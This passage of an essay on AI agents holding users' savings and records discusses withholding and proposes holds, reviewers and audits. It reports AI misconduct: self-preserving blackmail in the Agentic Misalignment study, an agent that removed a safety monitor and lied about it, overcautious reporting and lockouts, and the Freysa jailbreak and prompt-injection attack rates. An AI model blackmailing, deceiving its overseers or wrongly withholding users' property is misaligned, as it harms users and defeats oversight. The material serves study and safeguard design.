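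Locking someone out is a form of withholding, and Opus 4 did it for the reason that supporters of withholding to protect others would give. If the trial data were false, patients could die. But a model can misjudge whether it is in such a situation. Anthropic's researchers examined this later the same year with *Petri* (2025), a tool in which one AI model plays the user and simulates the setting while another is tested. They ran 14 models through 111 scenarios and separately examined when models report wrongdoing. Some models tried to report a company even when what it was doing was plainly harmless, such as pouring clean water into the sea or putting sugar in sweets.

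Those models seem to have responded to familiar story elements, such as the secret memo and the worried employee, more than to the harm. Ruth's request also follows a familiar pattern. An elderly woman writes late at night, wants all her money sent to a stranger and asks the agent not to tell her family. Most stories that begin this way are about fraud, and a model trained on thousands of them may be confident that her case is fraud for that reason alone.

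A model may also act against people to avoid being replaced. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. The models learned that an executive meant to replace them that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in an ordinary office. But a user who moves her savings to another company's agent is also replacing the first agent, which already controls money she needs.

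All these models are now out of date, and their developers have trained their successors to behave differently. Recent events give some reason to doubt that the training has been enough. Constantin mentions an incident that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, a week before it published the new Spec, in which an agent removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. That was a failure of openness as well as obedience. If an agent withheld Ruth's money and then denied it, she might spend the night arguing with her bank.

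### Custodians that outsiders can fool

An agent can also fail by releasing what it should keep. In November 2024, the developers of a game called Freysa put an AI agent in charge of a pot of cryptocurrency and told it never to transfer the money. Anyone could send the agent a message for a fee, most of which went into the pot, and whoever persuaded it to transfer the money would win the whole pot. The first 481 messages failed, but the 482nd convinced the agent that the function for paying money out had a different purpose, and it sent the winner about $47,000.

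Freysa had a simple rule and no discretion, but the winner got round the rule by misleading the agent about what it was doing. Only one of 482 attempts succeeded, but a low success rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt on a custodian has a one in 500 chance of working, a thief who makes 500 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting the money. An agent that holds people's savings therefore needs limits outside the model that no message can change.

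The players in Freysa spoke to the agent openly, but attackers can also hide instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent reads while working, a technique called *prompt injection*. The agent may then carry out the attacker's request as if its user had made it. OpenAI's 2025 Spec gave no authority to quoted text or the output of tools, so an agent should not treat a request for payment in an email as an instruction. Models have not always followed this rule.

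Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the problem in *AgentDojo*, a set of simulated workplaces with 97 ordinary tasks, such as handling email and online banking, and 629 security tests. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases, and adding a separate program to detect attacks reduced this to 8%. In Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), attacks on an agent that works in a web browser succeeded in 23.6% of tests without special protections and 11.2% with them. In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (November 2025), the company reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 against an attacker who could adapt his methods, and said that even this left a meaningful risk.

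This is rapid progress, and return on demand depends on it. A 1% attack success rate is still high for an agent that reads a hundred emails a day, though few people receive a skilful attack every day.

Forgery can also cause an agent to withhold money wrongly. Suppose Ruth's son learns that her agent may withhold her money if it suspects fraud. He could send her an email that appears to come from her bank, warning that criminals are coaching elderly customers to empty their accounts and that these customers often say they are moving house. The email contains evidence but no instruction for the agent to resist, so a model that considers context carefully, as OpenAI's new Spec asks, would take it into account. When Ruth then says she has found a flat, the agent has a false reason to disbelieve her.

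The more discretion an agent has, the more an attacker can gain by lying to make it suspicious of its principal. The lie gains him nothing if the agent must return what it holds on demand, but it gains him a day if the agent can impose a 24-hour hold, which may be all the time Ruth's son needs.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to test directly whether an AI custodian will return a user's own property when it suspects this will cause harm. The closest experiments measure whether a model gives dangerous advice, declines a task, or exposes its employer.

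Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026), in *EEFA*, propose a broader evaluation of agents that scores autonomy, harm avoidance, transparency, privacy and accountability. They have not yet run their test scenarios, which would include irreversible actions and users who interrupt a task midway. Withholding needs its own test because autonomy counts for a quarter of the total score. An agent that never respected a user's control but did everything else perfectly would still score 7.5 out of 10.

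A direct test could work as follows:

1. Researchers give a model a simulated bank account, a store of passwords and a folder of medical records, all belonging to a user. In half the runs the user has her own logins. In the other half the agent has sole control.
2. They write the requests in matched sets. Every set ends with the same message asking for everything back, but the earlier conversation points to a fraud, an impostor, a suicidal user, a threat to someone else, or an honest user in a hurry. Some versions differ only in spelling or dialect.
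3. They give the model no policy on withholding in some runs, and in others tell it to follow one of the five positions.
4. They record what the agent releases and when, what it tells the user, whom else it contacts, and whether it pays when a hold runs out.

The most important comparison is between the two halves of the first step. An agent that understands the difference between declining to help and withholding someone's money should refuse less often when the user has no other way to reach it. If it refuses equally often in both conditions, it is treating cases where it has sole control of the money like ordinary requests for help, and the rules developers have published so far would not correct this.

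Such a study would have to be large, because a custodian's errors matter even when they are rare. Distinguishing a 1% rate of wrongful refusals from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 honest requests for each version of the agent. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 honest requests without a wrongful refusal. Simulated users make these numbers practical, but the study would also need real people, because a model imitating a frightened 71-year-old woman may write more like other models than like her.

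A model may also behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was being evaluated. OpenAI now tells GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation. This is the right instruction, but there is no guarantee that GPT will follow it.

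Testing agents with real money would help show how well they make this decision. A company could give several thousand volunteers $50 each, let an agent hold the money for a month while it ran small errands for them, and have them ask for it back in their own words at any hour. Some would have agreed beforehand to play a fraud victim, with a researcher on the telephone telling them what to type. If the agent refused anyone, the company would pay that person directly the next morning. The company could then measure how often its agent refused legitimate requests and how often it released money in the staged frauds, which no developer has yet published.

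## Safeguards against abuse of the power to withhold

Guardians, banks and employers have often misused powers they held for someone else's protection, and an AI custodian could misuse the power to withhold in similar ways. A trial with volunteers would show how often an agent refuses people by mistake. It would show much less about how a company that profits from those mistakes will act afterwards, because the company can behave well during the trial.

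### How protection goes wrong

April Parks came to the home of Rudy and Rennie North, an elderly couple in the Las Vegas area, in 2013 and told them to pack. They had never met her, but a court had made her their guardian without hearing from them. Parks took control of their money and billed them for her work. She later pleaded guilty to exploiting people in her care, and in 2019 a judge sentenced her to 16 to 40 years in prison. Her income came from the people she looked after, so she earned more whenever a court found another person incapable.

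An AI company could profit less visibly, by keeping customers who want to leave. The Cardozo Clinic, a New York law-school clinic that represents poorer investors for free, lists signs that could support a belief in fraud. They include the rapid sale of long-held investments and a newly linked bank account. A customer moving her savings to a competitor can show both signs, so an AI agent could mistake her transfer for fraud and block it. The company could keep customers this way by being slow to fix these false alarms, without telling its agent to stop anyone from leaving.

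A company can also gain from withholding by saving money on investigations. During the pandemic, Bank of America issued the cards that several American states used to pay unemployment benefits. In late 2020 it began using an automated filter that froze accounts based on a few simple signs of fraud. Two federal regulators fined the bank a total of $225 million in 2022, and one of them, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, found that people who had done nothing wrong had struggled to get their accounts unfrozen.

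Withholding property also gives the holder leverage over its owner. Employers in several Gulf states have kept the passports of foreign domestic workers, often saying that this was for safekeeping, and have demanded money or more work before returning them. The International Labour Organization counts the practice as a sign of forced labour. An AI company could offer to release Ruth's savings if she renewed her subscription, gave up her right to sue or let the agent call her son. Calling her son might sound like a kind suggestion, but she would have little choice if she needed the money that night.

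Disapproval is harder to detect, because someone who disapproves may sincerely think he is protecting the other person. California law once let a court appoint a conservator for an adult who was likely to be deceived by "artful or designing persons". The parents of five young adults in the Unification Church used this law to get temporary control of them so that "deprogrammers" could talk them out of their faith. In *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), an appeal court ruled for the young adults. It doubted that judges could decide whether a conversion came from faith or manipulation without judging the faith itself.

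An agent that regards a church as a cult may likewise rate a donation to it as a probable scam, yet allow a donation of the same size to a museum. Riedl and Desai give a milder example. A user wants a record player for under $500, and the agent passes over the cheapest seller because another has promised to help end animal cruelty, which the agent was trained to value. They regard this as disloyal, since the user pays more to serve the agent's values.

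Some groups may also have to wait for their money more often than others. In the 1920s, oil made many members of the Osage Nation in Oklahoma rich. Federal law limited how much of their own money they could draw unless officials had certified them as competent. Courts also gave many of them white guardians, some of whom stole from them. The courts nearly always appointed guardians for people with only Osage ancestors but rarely for people of mixed ancestry.

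An AI company that would never write a rule about ancestry could write one about language that has a similar effect. The Cardozo Clinic's list of warning signs includes "unusual grammar or tone" under changes in how a customer communicates. This sign is sensible if an agent compares a customer's messages with that customer's earlier ones, but an agent that compares them with the average customer's will keep stopping people who write in a second language.

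Finally, temporary measures can last too long. A Los Angeles court put the singer Britney Spears under a temporary conservatorship in February 2008, and it lasted until November 2021. Other people controlled her money throughout, although she was well enough to record albums and perform in Las Vegas for four years. Brokers' holds can also outlast their limits. PIABA reports that its members have had cases in which firms froze accounts for more than 55 days on unreasonable suspicions, without an extension from a regulator or court. It gives no figures, and its members represent customers against brokers, but these firms apparently ignored an existing deadline.

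A note in an agent's memory could have the same effect as an unlimited hold. If the agent records "possible cognitive decline" after one confused evening, it may interpret every later request in light of it, and a new model may receive the note without the conversation that led to it.

### An agent with two masters

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) examines the conflict of interest behind several of these abuses. One example is Amazon's "Buy for Me", an agent that buys goods from other companies' websites while shoppers stay in Amazon's app. Amazon has an incentive to keep shoppers in the app and collect data on each purchase, and it does not tell them how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives.

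They want a legal duty of loyalty for the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting in fields such as finance and health care. Unlike Marks, Genasci Smith and colleagues expect that it will take a statute or regulation, because a user doesn't control an agent directly enough for the ordinary law of agency to apply. Under their proposal, companies would have at least these duties:

- They would disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent.
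- They would not let the agent steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- They would use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gave informed consent to something else.
- They would get her consent before the agent took certain high-stakes actions.

These duties suit an agent that might buy the wrong thing. An agent can withhold Ruth's savings without taking any action that needs her consent, so the last duty would not protect her. The rule against steering would help more if courts accepted that keeping her money in the company's own account steers her toward the company's product.

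A draft bill from Senator Mark Warner, the AI AGENT Act, would forbid an agent from benefiting its provider "to the detriment of the user". A company could claim that a hold was for Ruth's benefit, and a court might take months to decide. Rules about facts an inspector can check, such as whether the company earned fees during the hold, would be easier to enforce.

### The dispute over months-long freezes

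Groups that deal with these cases disagree about FINRA's proposal to let brokers hold an older customer's money for up to 145 business days. The brokers' associations SIFMA and FSI (2026) support it, as does the Cardozo Clinic, but PIABA calls the period "way too long". In *ASA Releases Comments to FINRA on Protecting Seniors from Financial Fraud*, Chris Iacovella, president of the American Securities Association, which represents regional brokers, warns against making investors "who have done everything right" endure "months-long freezes".

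According to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026), the association thinks a 145-day hold would be excessive in many cases and suggests partial holds, limits on trading or closer monitoring instead. But it also wants firms to be able to turn the proposed short delay for suspected fraud into the longer hold for older customers. A 71-year-old customer who expected to wait a week or two could then wait several months.

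The Cardozo Clinic supports the extension because investigations by adult protective services can be slow. It cites a national median of 36 days, with medians of 72 in Kentucky, 81 in Vermont, 90 in New Hampshire and 113 in Washington State. The current limit of 55 business days is 77 calendar days, which is already enough for a typical investigation nationally and in Kentucky. The proposed limit is 203 calendar days, 90 days longer than Washington's median. The figures cover investigations of every kind, and financial ones tend to take longer, but they still support extra time in slow states more than a much longer limit everywhere.

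NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, asks FINRA to publish data supporting the extension or identify what else it relies on. It also recalls reports from its 2015 consultation on its own model law for the states that long holds had left customers with unpaid bills and bounced cheques. Some older people had reportedly split their pills or stopped taking them because their money was late.

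The Cardozo Clinic proposes protecting customers' autonomy by letting them set their own thresholds for large transfers and opt out of any safeguard above a regulatory minimum. Firms would have to document each case in which a customer confirmed that she wanted to go ahead despite a warning. The clinic also wants examples of what justifies a delay, such as a first transfer to an unfamiliar recipient, so that firms don't act arbitrarily.

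The thresholds would work well for an AI custodian, which could ask Ruth for her thresholds during setup. The record of her confirmation could help her show she had insisted on payment, but it would also help the company refuse to compensate her if she was wrong. The examples would help her less, because an unfamiliar account, unusual writing and secrecy are all on the clinic's lists.

Bill Singer, a securities lawyer, thinks the main flaw in FINRA's proposal is that it doesn't adequately cover what happens when a firm is wrong. He imagines an older customer whose broker freezes her account because of apparent cognitive decline. She denies it, produces medical evidence and demands her money. Singer wants a fast, independent review, and warns that firms should not treat her objection as proof of incapacity. An AI custodian would make this problem worse, because it could treat thousands of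 objections as further evidence of confusion.

### Telling the principal

The first safeguard is for the custodian to *state its grounds*. Singer would require a firm to explain in writing, within three business days, which facts, behaviour and rules it is relying on. An AI agent could do this in seconds. Stated grounds make it harder to disguise disapproval as concern. An agent that objects to Ruth's church has to give another reason, which she can show is false.

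A language model can justify a decision with a convincing reason that played no part in it. The company should therefore publish a short list of permitted grounds and make the agent record which one applies, with its evidence, before a hold begins. The drawback is that fraudsters learn from the list and from the agent's explanations. The agent can limit this by naming the fact that prompted the hold, such as a mismatch between the payee's name and the account, without revealing how suspicious a request must be to trigger one.

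*Immediate notice* prevents the company from presenting a hold as a technical delay, and gives Ruth time to borrow money or change her plans. NASAA points out that FINRA's proposal would require notice of the first extension beyond 55 days but not of the next two, even though a customer has the same reasons to want notice each time. PIABA wants notices in writing.

An AI custodian may control the inbox that the notice goes to, so when Ruth signs up, she should choose a second channel that the custodian cannot read or block, such as text messages or a friend's telephone number. She then has to keep those contact details up to date, and someone else may see the notice.

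### Ending the hold and limiting what it covers

*A fixed end with release by default* keeps a hold from continuing just because nobody has reviewed the case. But some victims will lose their money when the time runs out. The Cardozo Clinic describes a 78-year-old retiree from Brooklyn who met a fraudster on WhatsApp and sent him over $155,000 in several transfers. He had kept her trust for months, so he could probably have kept it through a one-day hold. The clinic thinks a conversation with her broker or her daughter would have saved her, which is a reason to arrange such a conversation early in the hold.

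The agent should also use *the mildest measure that is sufficient*. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts because a faulty automated filter flagged a deposit as possibly fraudulent. The bank did this even when it could have taken a less harmful step, such as holding only the suspicious deposit. Customers lost access to all their money at the bank for an average of at least two weeks.

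A company would gain more leverage over its customers by freezing everything at the first suspicion than by using a narrower hold. A narrow hold takes more work to design, and it can fail if the agent misidentifies the dangerous payment. But it makes mistakes less harmful, so it is usually worth the extra effort.

*Keeping living expenses available* protects people from the harm NASAA describes. With her bills paid and some spending money, Ruth could also refuse an unfair demand and wait for the hold to end. A fraudster might persuade her to send him the spending money, perhaps $2,000, but that risk is reasonable to accept to make sure that no hold leaves her without medicine.

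### Removing the company's interest

*The custodian should not benefit from a hold.* During a hold, it should stop charging fees and pay Ruth any interest it earns on the money. At 4% a year, $84,000 earns about $9 in a day but nearly $1,900 over 203 days, so this rule costs an honest company almost nothing unless the hold is long.

A company gains more from keeping a customer than from the interest on money it holds, so once it has confirmed that Ruth is the one asking, it should not be able to hold a transfer to her own account at another company. Thieves sometimes open accounts in their victims' names, so the company would first have to check that she opened the account herself. Even then, a company that must reimburse fraud victims gains from stopping payments, whatever the rules on fees.

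*The company should attach no conditions to the return.* Ruth should not have to renew a subscription, give up her right to sue, see a doctor or explain herself to her son. The company can still confirm her identity and invite her to talk to someone trained in fraud. If she declines, the hold still ends when it otherwise would have. The drawback is that some victims would have changed their minds if the company had insisted on the conversation.

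*Compensation for wrongful holds* gives the company a reason to reduce false alarms. The company could pay an honest customer $100 for each day she waited, plus any losses she can document, without her having to prove carelessness. It should pay much more if it missed its own deadline. Some people might provoke holds to collect the $100, so the company would need a yearly limit on the daily payments, though not on compensation for documented losses.

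The company might respond by never withholding anything. That would be good if its agent was usually wrong, but bad for fraud victims it could have helped. Requiring the company to warn people about probable fraud would reduce this danger, because it would still have to act on its suspicions.

### Someone outside the company

*A human reviewer independent of the provider* is the best protection against a company that profits by withholding on suspicion. When an American clinic refuses a patient her records, it must let her ask for a review by someone who took no part in the refusal, but the clinic chooses the reviewer. In Singapore, appeals against a restriction order go to the head of the police force that issued it. Singer goes further and proposes that FINRA appoint the reviewers, who would have to start within five business days and decide within ten. They would normally release the money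 if credible evidence contradicted the firm's suspicion.

A ten-day review is too slow for a 24-hour hold. Several AI companies could instead pay a fixed annual fee for a shared night service that assigns the reviewers. If a company paid for each case or could choose its reviewer, the service would have a reason to please it. A reviewer should also talk to Ruth before seeing the agent's estimate of the risk, because the estimate might lead him to mistake an ordinary answer for confusion. The service would cost more than using the company's own staff, and a stranger would learn about Ruth's troubles.

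The reviewer needs a log that neither the agent nor the company can alter. It should show what the agent saw, the reasons it gave, every message about the hold, who approved it and when the money moved. The reviewer can then spot repeated holds and reasons that change after a complaint. But a log recording that Ruth may be suicidal or afraid of her son is itself dangerous. InvestmentNews reports a similar concern from the American Securities Association, that large collections of investors' data make breaches more damaging. Each company should therefore keep its own log, give Ruth a copy only through a channel she has confirmed is safe, and delete the personal details after a few years.

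### When a notice would alert an abuser

FINRA's rules let a firm leave a suspected abuser out of its notices. This keeps the information from a suspect who has his own phone, but not from one who reads the customer's messages or is sitting next to her.

Suppose Ruth's son knows the code to her phone. If the company texts her that it has paused her $84,000 transfer because a relative may be pressuring her, he can read the text and learn that she is moving her savings and that someone suspects him. But if the company sends her nothing, she may order a taxi and wait for money that isn't coming.

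The agent can resolve much of this by telling Ruth about the hold before it explains the reason. It should tell her immediately, in the conversation where she made the request, that the transfer is on hold for a safety check, when it will go through and whom she can call. Anyone reading that conversation has already seen her request, so the notice reveals little more. The agent should wait before sending the notice to her second channel, and should give her the reason only once someone has reached her while she is alone.

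The reviewer should call Ruth and ask questions she can answer with yes or no. If her son picks up, the reviewer should not mention the transfer or pretend to be someone else. If nobody can reach Ruth safely, the hold still ends on time.

When the agent is protecting another person from its principal, explaining why it is withholding something could put that person at greater risk. If a man's former girlfriend has warned the company that he is trying to find her, the agent should tell him that it is withholding the login to the phone account and how to challenge the decision, but show the warning only to the reviewer and, if necessary, the police.

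Fidelity, a large broker, wants firms to have discretion over whether to give notice of suspected fraud when the customer is neither old nor impaired. This would let a firm keep quiet when giving notice would be dangerous, but it could also keep quiet to avoid an awkward call. An AI company should need the independent reviewer's approval each time it delays giving the reason for a hold, and should never be able to hide the hold itself from the principal. Once the hold is over, it should give her the full explanation by a safe route.

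### An audit a reviewer could run

Singer wants firms to report how many holds they impose, how long the holds last and how many turn out to be unfounded. An outside auditor could calculate all of this from an AI company's log and call customers to find out what happened afterwards.

Suppose a small company has 20,000 users and a 24-hour limit on holds. Over a year its agent held 200 payments, and independent reviewers examined them all. They reversed a hold if they found no good reason for it and upheld the others until the deadline or until the customer cancelled the payment. The auditor divides the users by whether English is their first language, which they had stated voluntarily:

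| | English is first language | English is second language |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Payments held | 120 | 80 |
| Payments held per 1,000 users | 7.5 | 20 |
| Holds reversed | 90 (75%) | 72 (90%) |
| Holds upheld per 1,000 users | 1.9 | 2 |

Reviewers reversed 162 of the 200 holds, or 81%, which is unsurprising because most flagged payments are honest. A reversal rate of 5% might be more worrying, because it could mean that reviewers approve whatever the agent does. The auditor should give a sample of the cases to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's decisions, and check how often the two agree.

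The median hold lasts three hours, well below the limit. But the company's log lists 211 holds for 200 payments, because the agent sometimes started a new hold on the same payment. One woman waited six days, which the company counted as six one-day holds. The auditor should therefore measure each wait from the first request to the final release and report the longest waits along with the median.

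The most serious finding is that the agent held payments from second-language users nearly three times as often as payments from other users, although reviewers upheld about the same number of holds per 1,000 users in each group. Nearly all of the difference came from false alarms. Reviewers upheld only eight holds in the smaller group, so its true rate of justified holds could be twice as high, but even that would not explain the gap.

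The auditor can then test for the cause by having someone correct the English in the 80 held requests, without changing the meaning, and running them through a copy of the agent. She could not run this test on a human bank clerk. If the copy releases 45 of the requests, the company has been delaying people's money because of their grammar.

*Harm after release* requires calls to customers 90 days later. Of the 38 people whose holds the reviewers upheld, 22 had cancelled their payments. The other 16 still wanted to pay and got their money at the deadline, and seven of them lost it to fraud. Two of the 162 people whose holds the reviewers reversed were also defrauded. The auditor should also check a sample of payments the agent never held, because the agent may have missed some frauds.

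Before extending its deadline because of those seven losses, the company should find out whether the victims would have believed a warning on the second or third day, and what harm another day would have done to the nine who were right. The auditor should also ask the 162 people how the delay affected them. If twelve had paid late fees and one had lost a flat, an audit that counted only frauds would have left out those harms.
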